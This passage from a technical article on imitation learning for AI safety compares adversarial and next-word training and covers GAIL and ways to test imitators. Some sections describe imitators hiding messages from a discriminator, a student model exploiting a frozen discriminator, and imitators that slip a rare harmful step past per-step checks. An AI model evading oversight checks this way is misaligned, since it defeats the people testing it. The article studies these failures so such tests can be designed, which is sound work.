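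|---|---|---|
| Next-word training, most probable word each time | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Next-word training, words drawn at random by their probabilities | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, a reward after every word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Adversarial training doubled the rate at which replies fooled the discriminator, from 4.9% to 9.8%, but the discriminator was still right 90% of the time, so the imitator was not indistinguishable from humans. The plain next-word model with random sampling came closest to passing, even though its replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. The discriminator evidently couldn't track a conversation well enough to detect these faults. Li and colleagues had anticipated this problem and had tested their discriminators on cases with a known right answer, such as real replies against random ones. The discriminator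 they used was off by 19 percentage points on average.

Human judges preferred the adversarial system to an earlier chatbot that reranked its candidate replies. It won 62% of 200 comparisons and lost 18%, and it did better still over longer conversations. But the judges were choosing the better reply, not deciding whether a person wrote it. In preliminary experiments on machine translation, the same training brought no clear improvement.

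### Likelihood training pulls ahead

Other adversarial text systems appeared around the same time, and their developers mostly reported better sentences than likelihood training produced. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* that this apparent advantage was largely an artefact of measurement. A language model divides its score for each word by a setting called temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. At a low temperature, the model mostly picks the words it scores highest, so the sentences are better but more alike. At a temperature of zero, the model that Caccia and colleagues trained on news wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

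"Language GANs Falling Short" reports that lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained model was enough to beat the adversarial systems on quality. In one standard test, a small neural network stands in for the human writer, so it is possible to calculate exactly how improbable it finds each machine sentence (lower is better). The best of four published adversarial systems scored 6.91. The likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at close to zero, where its output has almost no variety. Because this measure gives its best score to a model that repeats itself, it is of little use for judging imitation.

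Caccia and colleagues therefore compared quality and variety together, over a range of temperatures. On news text, they measured quality by how many of a system's five-word sequences appear in real news, and variety by how much its sentences overlap with each other, where less overlap is better. The strongest adversarial system scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 for overlap. A likelihood-trained model at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both, with 0.32 and 0.41. Real news scored 0.23 and 0.24, so both systems overshot the text they were imitating. The likelihood-trained model was at least as good in every other comparison, even though Caccia and colleagues had tried 300 configurations of their own adversarial system and only a sixth as many of the likelihood-trained model. Their best adversarial systems had long pretraining and very small learning rates, so adversarial training had changed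 them the least after likelihood training.

They also saw variety drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. This matters for a safety test because an imitator that no longer gives the person's less common replies can still look right in any single answer. A discriminator can detect the loss only if it is given many answers together.

The argument for adversarial training had been that it avoids exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model continues human text in next-word training but its own text in use, where its mistakes may build up. Caccia and colleagues concluded that this mismatch did less damage than the difficulties of adversarial training. *InitialGAN* (2022) later claimed the first adversarial text model to beat next-word training without any pretraining, but named slow training as a serious limitation, because the imitator must write every training sample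 one word at a time.

### Taylor's alternative

Jessica Taylor proposed likelihood training for safety reasons. She worried that an imitator could hide messages in its answers that the discriminator wouldn't detect, so she suggested scoring the system on the human's text instead of its own. The system reads the beginning of a string that a person wrote and predicts the next bit. It is scored by a rule under which reporting its actual probabilities gives the best score on average. To produce an answer, it draws bits one at a time from its own predictions. Training never scores these answers, so it doesn't reward the system for putting anything extra in them.

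Next-word prediction can be harder than imitation. Suppose a person picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and writes a line such as "221 = 13 × 17". A machine can imitate this easily by doing the same. But a machine that predicts from left to right has to write the product first and then find its factors. If the primes have several hundred digits, no known method can do that on an ordinary computer.

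Taylor's extension lets the system work in a different order. It first produces some auxiliary data A, and a fixed function f then turns A into the string. For the line about primes, A could be the two factors. For an English sentence, A could be the parse tree, which sets out how the words group into phrases. The system's predictions now define a probability p(A) for each possible A, and the probability of a string S is the total for every A that produces it. There may be far too many of these to add up. The system therefore looks at the string the human wrote and proposes a second distribution, q, over values of A that would have produced it. Importance sampling then gives the total:

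p(S) = average of p(A)/q(A), over A drawn from q

Take "I saw the man with the telescope", which has two parse trees, because either the speaker or the man may have the telescope. Suppose p gives the first tree a probability of 0.03 and the second 0.01, so that p(S) is 0.04. (Real sentences are much less probable than this.)

| q for the two trees | p/q for the two trees | Average |
|---|---|---|
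| 60%, 40% | 0.05, 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100%, 0% | 0.03, never drawn | 0.03 |

The average is correct as long as q covers every tree that p allows, and too low if q leaves one out. If q matches the true 3-to-1 odds between the trees, a single draw gives the exact answer.

The system supplies both p and q, so it is scored on the average *logarithm* of p/q, which prevents it from inflating its score through its choice of q. With the 60/40 proposal, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.038, slightly under the true 0.04, and no choice of q can push it above the true value. One reply to Taylor pointed out that her scheme closely resembles the variational autoencoder, an existing kind of generative model trained on this kind of lower bound. The proposal q is used only in training. In use, the system draws an A from p and applies f.

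### The unsolved Sudoku

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares the two approaches and calls the predictive one retrodiction, because the system must assign high probability to the human's answer in hindsight. In its example, the imitator can't solve Sudoku puzzles that people always solve. A discriminator that has learned this can identify the imitator's output by checking the grid. Against a perfect imitation, the discriminator's accuracy would be 50%, so accuracy reliably above that indicates a flaw.

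A prediction loss has no such reference point. In the two-answer example from the first section, the person gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%. A perfect imitator has an average loss of 0.50 nats, and one that splits its answers 60/40 has a loss of 0.59. An operator who sees only the 0.59 can't tell whether the imitator is poor or the person is a little less predictable than expected. With essays, the person's unpredictability is large and unknown, so the loss added by a serious failure can go unnoticed.

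The adversarial method also has a guarantee that retrodiction lacks. If some efficient program imitates the human well, an imitator can score well by running that program. Nobody has shown that a human who is easy to imitate is also easy to model in a way that provably gives the human's answers a high probability. Ciphers are a likely counterexample. Suppose a person picks a random 40-digit key and publishes the thousand random-looking digits that a cipher generates from it. A machine can do the same with its own random key. But to show that the person's digits had a probability of 1 in 10^40 rather than 1 in 10^1000, the machine would have to recover the person's key, which a good cipher is designed to prevent.

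The adversarial guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because training may never find a good strategy even if one exists. Something like this happened to the chatbot when its training broke down.

### Turning a discriminator into a better predictor

Training an imitator against a discriminator is closely related to training it to predict the next word. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) prove in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* that anyone with a working discriminator can use it to lower the model's prediction loss.

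Let f(x) be the discriminator's score for text x, from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that x seems more likely to be machine-written. The discriminator's advantage, a, is its average score on machine text minus its average score on human text, and its accuracy is one half plus a/2. Multiplying the model's probability of each text x by e^(−a·f(x)), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new model in which high-scoring texts are less likely and the rest are more likely. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that the new model's loss on the human sample is lower by at least a²/2.

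The multiplication lowers the average log probability of human text by a times the average suspicion of human text. The rescaling raises the log probability of every text by −log Z, where Z is the average of e^(−a·f(x)) over machine text. Because e^(−r) is at most 1 − r + r²/2 for r ≥ 0, and log Z is at most Z − 1, the rescaling adds at least a times the average suspicion of machine text, minus a²/2. The two average suspicions differ by a, so the net gain is at least a² − a²/2, or a²/2.

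In the two-answer example, suppose the discriminator gives answer B a suspicion of 1 and answer A a suspicion of 0. The machine answers B 40% of the time and the person 20%, so the difference, a, is 0.2. Reweighting changes the machine's split from 60/40 to about 65/35 and cuts its loss from 0.592 to 0.557, a drop of 0.035, which is more than the guaranteed 0.02. Further rounds bring the machine closer to the person's 80/20 split.

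Because the loss can't go below zero, there can be at most 2L/a² rounds if each uses a discriminator with an advantage of at least a, where L is the starting loss. Eventually no discriminator of the available kind has that much of an advantage. If no such reweighting would lower a model's loss, no discriminator of that kind can tell its output from the human sample. Lowering prediction loss therefore makes a model's output harder to distinguish from human text by the end of the process, though not necessarily at every step. For example, a model's spelling can improve while a discriminator still recognizes its output by its factual errors.

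Conversely, if another model has a lower loss on the same human text, comparing the two models' probabilities gives a discriminator that can tell the worse model's text from human text. Its advantage is at least the gap in loss divided by 2 log C, where the two models' probabilities for any text differ by at most a factor of C.

Several assumptions limit what this means for a real test, including that the developer can build the new model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a model of human ages that can only spread probability evenly from 0 up to some maximum. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person alive when they wrote, because any lower maximum would give that person's age zero probability. The model then puts about 17% of humanity over 100, which any discriminator would detect. A model with a lower maximum would be much harder to detect.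 Neural language models can avoid this problem, at least in principle, because a developer can add the discriminator to the network as another feature. But each addition makes the network larger, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest training a larger model from the start.

Reweighting also can't produce behavior that starts with zero probability. Christiano's robot never stacked blocks in 3 seconds, so no reweighting could make it do so. Language models give every string at least some probability, so the argument applies better to text than to robots.

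Rescaling over every possible text is not feasible, so the practical version of the theorem works one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The discriminator is given the beginning of a human text, followed by either the real next token or the model's choice. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an algorithm that makes the discriminator's remaining advantage in this game as small as the developer likes in a reasonable running time. But small advantages can add up. With an average advantage of 0.001 per token, a discriminator could still be right every time about a 1,000-token answer. And because the text before the token is always human, the game doesn't measure how the model continues after its own mistakes.

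The theorem also measures everything on a finite sample of human text, which may not contain a rare output. Suppose a model matches the person exactly, except that one answer in 10,000 is disastrous and one the person would never give. Its loss is about 0.0001 nats higher than a perfect imitator's, and the best possible discriminator has an advantage of 0.0001. The choice of objective makes almost no difference for these outputs.

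### Adversarial training returns

Pretraining by next-word prediction produces a model of an enormous mixture of writers rather than of a single reference human. Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences or on problems whose answers a program can check, so the finished assistant is not a pure imitator of anyone. Since 2025, several groups have brought discriminators back for this later stage, starting from a model that already writes fluently.

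In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, from its text alone. The usual approach is next-word training on the larger model's answers, which *SODA* (2026) still describes as the standard baseline. Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 user prompts. Their discriminator is a copy of the small model that outputs a score for each answer, and it trains on pairs of answers to score GPT-5-Chat's above the small model's. The small model trains by reinforcement learning to raise the scores its answers receive. Before this, both networks go through one pass of warm-up, in which the small model does ordinary next-word training.

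GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the results against reference answers that it wrote itself. These are the scores for a 14-billion-parameter student on prompts like those in training and on Dolly, a different set:

| Model | Prompts like those in training | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 49.8 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Student after next-word training | 50.6 | 48.2 |
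| Student after adversarial training | 52.1 | 50.4 |

Adversarial training produced higher scores than next-word training for all five student models that Ye and colleagues tried. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the scores measure quality, not likeness. A student that outscores the model it is copying is not identical to it. The next-word student shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the adversarial student did, yet scored lower.

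Ye and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator after its training. Within about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it and was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A fixed discriminator is therefore an unreliable test of an imitator trained against it, because the imitator can score well without imitating well. Training against a discriminator that keeps learning is also difficult, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as turning the discriminator's scores into a useful training signal.

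Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied the idea to models that reason before they answer, and ran into Taylor's problem of hidden variables. The training data contain experts' answers but not the reasoning behind them. To calculate the probability of an expert's answer, the model would have to sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, just as Taylor's system had to sum over parse trees. Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by using a discriminator. The same language model writes answers and judges which of two answers came from the expert, with the option of declaring a tie.

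Cai and colleagues added the pairwise comparison and the tie because the simpler game became unstable. As the imitator approached the expert, a discriminator shown one answer at a time could only guess, and its guesses gave a mostly noisy training signal. The state that the safety proposal counts as success is therefore hard to maintain in training. They also store all past answers so that the discriminator doesn't forget what it learned from earlier ones, much as Christiano had recommended. On mathematics problems, their smallest model was right 41.3% of the time with the full method, 38.6% without ties, 36.9% without pairwise comparison and 35.4% without the store of old answers.

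With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 57.5% on the same kind of problems. Next-word training on the experts' answers scored 42.3%, and reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers scored 66.2%. For poetry, where no program can check the result, GPT-5 compared each machine poem with one by a human expert. It chose the adversarially trained model's poem over the human's in 25.0% of comparisons, and the next-word model's in 5.9%.

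The discriminator in this system compares only the answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead learns a reward for the reasoning, using worked demonstrations by people or stronger models. When the demonstrations contain no reasoning, as in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, even a perfect match on answers would not show whether the machine had reached them in a way that a person would.

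## Training an imitator to act: generative adversarial imitation learning

An imitator that writes an essay is done once the essay is written, but a robot or a program that operates a computer has to keep acting in situations that its earlier actions have changed. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The simplest way to train a policy is behavioral cloning, the counterpart of next-word prediction. The developer records the situations a person faced and the actions they took, then trains the policy to predict the action from the situation.

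The recordings cover only situations that the person got into. A good driver hardly ever drifts onto the verge, so the data contain few examples of steering back. If a small error by the cloned policy puts the car on the verge, the policy has learned little about how to recover, so it is likely to make a larger error and move the car still further from the situations in its training data.

Suppose the imitator makes an error at one step in a thousand in familiar situations. The table gives the average number of wrong steps per run.

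| Length of run | If the imitator recovers at once | If the first error spoils the rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit of this kind in 2010. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it, if the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, its expected loss over H steps is at most on the order of εH², and never more than H. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) states that the error rate alone cannot guarantee a lower limit for behavioral cloning.

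*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the difference in total reward between human and imitator, using the total variation distance between their action probabilities. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as one now. If the reward at each step lies between −R and R, the difference is at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average distance in the situations the human meets. With γ = 0.99, an average distance of one percentage point gives a bound of 200R, which is the largest difference possible. The best discriminator shown single actions would be right only 50.5% of the time against such an imitator, yet the bound guarantees nothing about the imitator's total reward over the run.

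Later theory finds that how fast errors grow depends on the kind of task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the growth as fairly benign when situations and actions come from a fixed list, and credits *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) with showing that a different loss function may remove the dependence on task length. Text fits this description, which may help explain why exposure bias did less damage to language models than researchers had feared. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure does not prevent this. More data may not help either, since the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that the deeper cause may be a policy that cannot represent what the expert does, as with Christiano's block-stacking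 robot.

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the developer runs the imitator, asks the human for the correct action in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. This requires a human to be available throughout training. Adversarial methods instead compare the imitator's runs with recordings made beforehand. Because the discriminator receives the situations as well as the actions, time spent on the road's verge counts against the imitator.

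### Apprenticeship learning and its two assumptions

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) begins with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and much else, and Abbeel and Ng doubted they could write down the right weights even though they could drive. They assumed that the driver's reward is a sum of known features, such as being in the middle lane or having just hit another car, each multiplied by an unknown weight.

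For each policy, they add up each feature over a run, with discounting, and average over many runs. The expected reward is the sum of these totals multiplied by their weights. An imitator that matches the human's totals therefore earns what the human earns, whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for such an imitator as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and measure its feature totals.
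2. Find the weights under which the human beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that earns as much as possible under those weights. Measure its totals, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer can test the policies by hand and choose one, or pick one at random before each run, with probabilities set so that the average totals come close to the human's. The weights in step 2 need not be the human's real ones, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends only on matching the totals.

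It also depends on having enough demonstrations to estimate those totals. With 64 features, a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible reward and 95% confidence, about 10 million demonstrations are enough by their formula. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, though it is a worst-case figure and far fewer may be enough.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano thought Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched his own game essentially perfectly, with step 2 as the discriminator and step 4 as the imitator, apart from two simplifying assumptions. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear in the given features, so a linear discriminator is enough, and that the imitator can optimize any such reward as well as the human can. Christiano was willing to accept linear classifiers, but he was mainly interested in the case where the imitator is less able than the human.

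The video game from the second section, in which only the human can collect stars, shows how the method then fails. Suppose the game has two features, scaled so that the person averages a score of 1 and 0.2 stars. The starting policy gets neither. The first set of weights mostly rewards score, so the machine learns to score 1 with no stars. Stars are now the only difference between it and the person, so the next set of weights rewards only stars. The machine cannot collect them, so it gets zero reward whatever it does, and nothing rewards it for continuing to score. The margin stays at 0.2 however long the algorithm runs. Abbeel and Ng keep their earlier policies, so a designer could go back to the one that scored well, whereas a single neural network trained continuously would have overwritten it.

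*Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* calls this kind of imitation conservative. The imitator has to do at least as well as the expert by every standard in a large class of preferences, which in effect forces it to copy closely. The guarantee covers only the standards in that class. For example, if an imitator is learning to drive and no feature records whether a cyclist was frightened, it can match the expert's total on every feature and still frighten cyclists.

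### Matching how often each thing happens

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, widened the class to every function of situation and action. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure, which gives each situation s and action a the value

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σ γ^t P(s_t = s)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and P(s_t = s) is the probability of being in situation s at step t. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of ρ(s, a) times the reward for (s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward under every reward function that depends only on situation and action.

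The policy can also be recovered from the measure by dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in situation s. An imitator with the human's occupancy measure therefore chooses each action with the human's probability in every situation the human reaches. Because both act in the same environment, matching occupancy measures makes any given run equally likely from either. In a situation the human never reaches, the division is zero by zero, so matching the measure does not determine what the imitator would do there.

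The argument assumes that the human and the imitator both choose on the basis of the current situation alone. Suppose a person alternates between checking the gauges on two boilers, starting with either at random, and the recorded situation doesn't include which gauge they checked last. An imitator that picks a gauge at random each time has the same occupancy measure. In any ten checks, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never looking at the second boiler, whereas the person looks at it five times. A discriminator shown one check at a time can only guess whether it came from the person or the imitator, but one shown two in a row would be right 75% of the time. The developer could fix this by adding the last check to the recorded situation, but only if someone recognises that it matters.

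Exact matching is also impractical. The demonstrations are a finite sample, so in a large environment nearly every pair of situation and action has a count of zero, and an imitator that matched the counts exactly could never produce any of those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore use a neural network as the discriminator, which generalizes from the pairs it has seen. Whether the discriminator penalizes an unseen pair then depends on how it generalizes, and the counts don't distinguish harmless unseen pairs from disastrous ones.

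### The objective and the algorithm

With D(s, a) as the probability that the pair came from the human, as in the first section (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round), the two networks train on

E_human[log D(s, a)] + E_imitator[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator raises this quantity and the imitator lowers it. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the discounted average of −log π(a|s), which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the entropy counts. The other two terms are those of an ordinary GAN, applied to occupancy measures, so when λ is zero, the imitator's occupancy measure exactly matches the human's at the optimum. A positive λ makes the imitator somewhat more random than the human.

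Training alternates between two updates:

1. Run the current policy and record its situations and actions. Adjust the discriminator to separate these pairs from the human's.
2. Treat log(1 − D(s, a)) as the cost of each step. For each action taken, estimate the total discounted cost from that point on, and shift the policy towards the actions with lower totals.

The total cost in step 2 counters the growth of errors. If an action looks human but leads to the verge, its total cost includes the cost of the unhuman-looking steps that follow. Estimates of the total cost are noisy, so Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

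### What the experiments showed

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body that has 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. The experts were neural networks that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true score. Each demonstration contained about 50 pairs of situation and action.

The table covers the six harder tasks. Its scores rescale the raw averages that Ho and Ermon report, so that a policy that acts at random scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. Each cell gives the result with the fewest demonstrations, then the result with the most.

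| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −4% / 84% | 101% / 108% |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1% / 95% | 101% / 100% |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0% / 24% | 73% / 102% |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39% / 77% | 76% / 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13% / 59% | 107% / 108% |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 82% / 98% | −61% / 89% |

The adversarial method needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning on every task except Reacher, where a small arm moves to a target. Adding a small entropy term (λ = 0.001) on Reacher raised the result with four demonstrations from −61% to 28%, still well behind cloning. Ho and Ermon left λ at zero on the other tasks. Some cloning figures look erratic. On Walker, cloning reached 89% with 11 demonstrations but only 24% with 25. For most of these tasks, the averages appear to come from a single trained policy.

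These scores measure competence, and a competent imitator can be easy to tell from its expert. The Humanoid expert averaged 9,575 points with a standard deviation of 1,751, so some of its runs went much worse than others. The imitator trained on 240 demonstrations averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of 61. A discriminator that saw the total score of each run could separate the two quite well, because the imitator does not reproduce the expert's bad runs. This difference is an improvement for a robot, but it is a mismatch under the proposed safety test, and training against a discriminator that judged one state-action pair at a time did not remove it. Averages can also hide failures. With four demonstrations on Walker, the imitator averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848.

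The method needs few demonstrations because it practises a great deal. The Humanoid imitator went through 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps, to learn from 80 demonstrations containing about 4,000 steps in total. Most of the other simulated bodies took 25 million, while behavioral cloning needs no practice. Ho and Ermon note that practice on this scale is comparable to what the experts needed to learn from the true score. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that such practice may be risky on physical systems. An imitator that is safe because it resembles a person is not yet safe while it is learning to resemble one, so it has to practise somewhere it can do no harm. A robot can practise in a simulator, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an agent that sends emails.

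Real people are also harder to imitate than trained networks. Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, called Ho and Ermon's setting "most favorable" because the expert and the imitator had the same body, simulator and network design. Merel's team instead used motion-capture recordings of people, including less than 30 seconds of walking. The recordings were noisy, and the simulated body did not match the people's bodies. When the discriminator received every joint angle and velocity, training went badly and the simulated arms jerked. When it received only the body's overall motion and the positions of the head, hands and feet, the walking looked far better.

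Showing the discriminator less was a sensible choice for animation, where it gave the developers a better result. They judged that result by watching videos, so they could see that the discarded joint angles did not matter. The same choice is awkward for a safety test, because nobody can easily check whether discarded inputs matter to a business decision.

### Whether imitation involves a reward

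Christiano had argued that a copying system is safer partly because nobody scores it on its effects on the world. Yet Abbeel and Ng's method and Ho and Ermon's both train on a reward at every round. Ho and Ermon's method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward or cost that would explain someone's behavior. They prove that a policy trained on a cost inferred this way, with no restriction on the cost's form, has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. In the proof, each pair of situation and action has its own cost, and these costs push the imitator away from pairs it visits more often than the expert does and towards those it visits less often.

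*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) starts from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person produces a run τ with probability e^(−c(τ))/Z. Here c(τ) is the cost of the run, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Higher-cost runs are possible but exponentially less likely.

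The imitator's own probability for the run, q(τ), is known, because the policy is a program that outputs probabilities. Finn and colleagues build it into the discriminator:

D(τ) = (e^(−c(τ))/Z) / (e^(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

The discriminator only has to learn the cost c and the number Z. Training it to separate human runs from the imitator's turns out to change c in exactly the way that fitting c to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood would. The imitator, for its part, minimizes the average of log(1 − D) − log D. With this D, that equals

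c(τ) + log q(τ) + log Z

Z is fixed while the imitator trains, so the imitator minimizes its average cost and maximizes its entropy. This is reinforcement learning on the inferred cost. With a discriminator of this form, adversarial imitation and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same procedure.

In the two-answer example from the first section, a person answers A 80% of the time and B 20%. The costs are the negative logarithms of these probabilities, 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B. An imitator that minimizes cost minus entropy also answers A 80% of the time. It answers A 94% of the time if entropy has half the weight, and always answers A if entropy has no weight. Imitation and pure optimization can therefore use the same reward and differ only in the weight on entropy. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) applies this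 overlap by cloning the expert first, then using the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as a starting reward for adversarial training. The cloned policy may drift from the expert's behavior over a long run, but its probabilities for single actions remain accurate near the situations the expert visits.

The imitator learns by trial and error to maximize a learned reward over a whole run, so it is wrong to describe the training as involving no reward. But the reward comes from a comparison with a person, and at the exact optimum it favors the person's behavior over anything more extreme. That protection is lost if someone keeps the learned reward and optimizes it hard without the entropy term, or if the imitator finds mistakes in a discriminator that has stopped learning.

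Training over whole runs also weakens one of the safeguards in Christiano's audit game. There, the imitator's reward depended on a single output, so it had no incentive to influence later rounds. Ho and Ermon's imitator does have an incentive to influence what happens later, because their method corrects errors by crediting each action with everything that follows. An imitator that could steer towards situations where the discriminator is inaccurate would get a higher reward for doing so.

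Christiano did not consider the use of a reward a defect. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he wrote that Abbeel and Ng's method directly imitates the expert even though it uses reinforcement learning as a tool, and that it reproduces every quirk a linear classifier can measure. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020) later supported his view by removing the reinforcement-learning step. Its discriminator contains a trainable policy in place of the cost, and compares the probabilities that this policy and the current imitator assign to the actions in a run. The environment's probabilities are the same for both and cancel out. Once the discriminator has learned to recognize the expert's runs, the policy inside it becomes the next imitator. The optimum is still the expert's behavior, but the method uses no explicit reward. The case for safety therefore has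 to rest on how closely the imitator matches the person, whether or not training used a reward.

The form of the discriminator affects what operators can inspect after training. In Ho and Ermon's method, the cost is implicit in the discriminator, and when the imitator matches perfectly, D is 1/2 everywhere, so operators can't learn anything about the cost from it. In the design by Finn and colleagues, the best c does not depend on the imitator, so operators could in principle examine it for signs that it assigns a low cost to a dangerous action.

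### Behaviors the imitator drops

Suppose a person passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but the imitator's policy can only represent steering choices clustered around a single direction. Maximum-likelihood training accounts for both habits by centering the policy on the direction in between, which leads into the obstacle. Adversarial training tends to produce a policy that passes on one side. According to Finn and colleagues, when a model is too limited to fit all of its data, likelihood training generally assigns probability to outputs the data never contain, while adversarial training produces realistic outputs with less variety.

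In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017), Wang, Merel and colleagues saw the loss of variety in a simulated two-legged walker. They trained 60 policies to walk forwards or backwards at various speeds, several with odd styles, and collected 1,200 ten-second demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's method blended the styles and produced much less variety than the demonstrations contained. The researchers added a separate network that summarises a demonstration as a short list of numbers. Both the policy and the discriminator receive this summary, so the imitator has to reproduce that particular demonstration instead of repeating one style. The resulting walkers kept the different styles and matched the demonstrated speeds better than the same system without adversarial training. Wang and colleagues compared speeds because, as they noted, the quality of an adversarially trained model is hard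 to measure.

This tendency can improve safety, because an imitator that sticks to a few of the person's habits is less likely to do something the person never does, such as driving into the obstacle. But some uncommon habits are precautions. If a driver pulls over in thick fog on one trip in fifty, an imitator can drop this habit and still look human on nearly every trip. As with the language models that lost variety, the difference is visible only across many runs.

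### A decisive step in a long run

An occupancy measure is an average over time. With γ = 0.995, the value Ho and Ermon used to estimate future costs, step 200 of a long run carries about 0.18% of the total weight. Suppose the human always presses "cancel" at that step, the imitator always presses "confirm", and their runs otherwise look the same to the discriminator. A discriminator shown the whole run would be right every time, but one shown a single state-action pair at a time, drawn according to these weights, can be right at most 50.09% of the time.

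A perfect discriminator would still correct the imitator, since it scores each state-action pair separately and would give "confirm" at that point a zero probability of being human. A real network learns by reducing its average error, and it can reduce that error far more by picking up small differences in the other steps, because this step accounts for under a fifth of a percent of its examples. The problem is smaller when the wrong action has visible consequences, as when a robot falls and spends the rest of the run on the floor. It is worst when the harm occurs after the run ends or outside the sensors' range.

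Showing the discriminator whole runs helps only if it can connect an outcome to the step that caused it. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano observed that a classifier may easily tell a winning sequence of moves in a board game from a losing one, but not a good move from a bad one, because a move's value depends on the rest of the plan, which the classifier may not understand. He suggested having the human and the imitator explain why each step is desirable, so that the discriminator can compare their reasons as well as their steps. A second system could learn to criticise the proposed steps. The training data would have to be more elaborate, because the human has to explain each demonstrated step as well as perform it.

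## Measuring whether an imitator passes

A finished imitator has to be tested however it was trained, and reusing the discriminator from training can give a badly misleading result. Take the two-answer question from the first section, which the person answers with A 80% of the time and B 20%. Suppose the imitator has been answering A every time, so the discriminator has learned to call A machine-made and B human. Training then shifts the imitator towards B, but overshoots and stops with it answering B 60% of the time. The old discriminator is now right only 30% of the time, so an operator who fails the imitator only when accuracy is above 50% would record a pass. A new discriminator trained on the finished imitator's answers would learn the opposite rule and be right 70% of the time.

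In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) note that a discriminator trained alongside a generator may be overfitted to that generator's quirks. They recommend withholding some real data and training a new discriminator on it after the generator is finished. This is a classifier two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution by training a classifier to separate them and measuring whether it beats chance on examples it has not seen.

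### The procedure

For an imitator of a person, the test goes like this:

1. Fix the test distribution. Write down the situations and how often each comes up before looking at any results, and give the human and the imitator the same situations and the same information.
2. Freeze the imitator, including its prompt and the way it picks words, which alone made a large difference to how often Li and colleagues' next-word chatbot fooled their discriminator.
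3. Collect human outputs that the imitator never trained on, and an equal number of outputs from the imitator.
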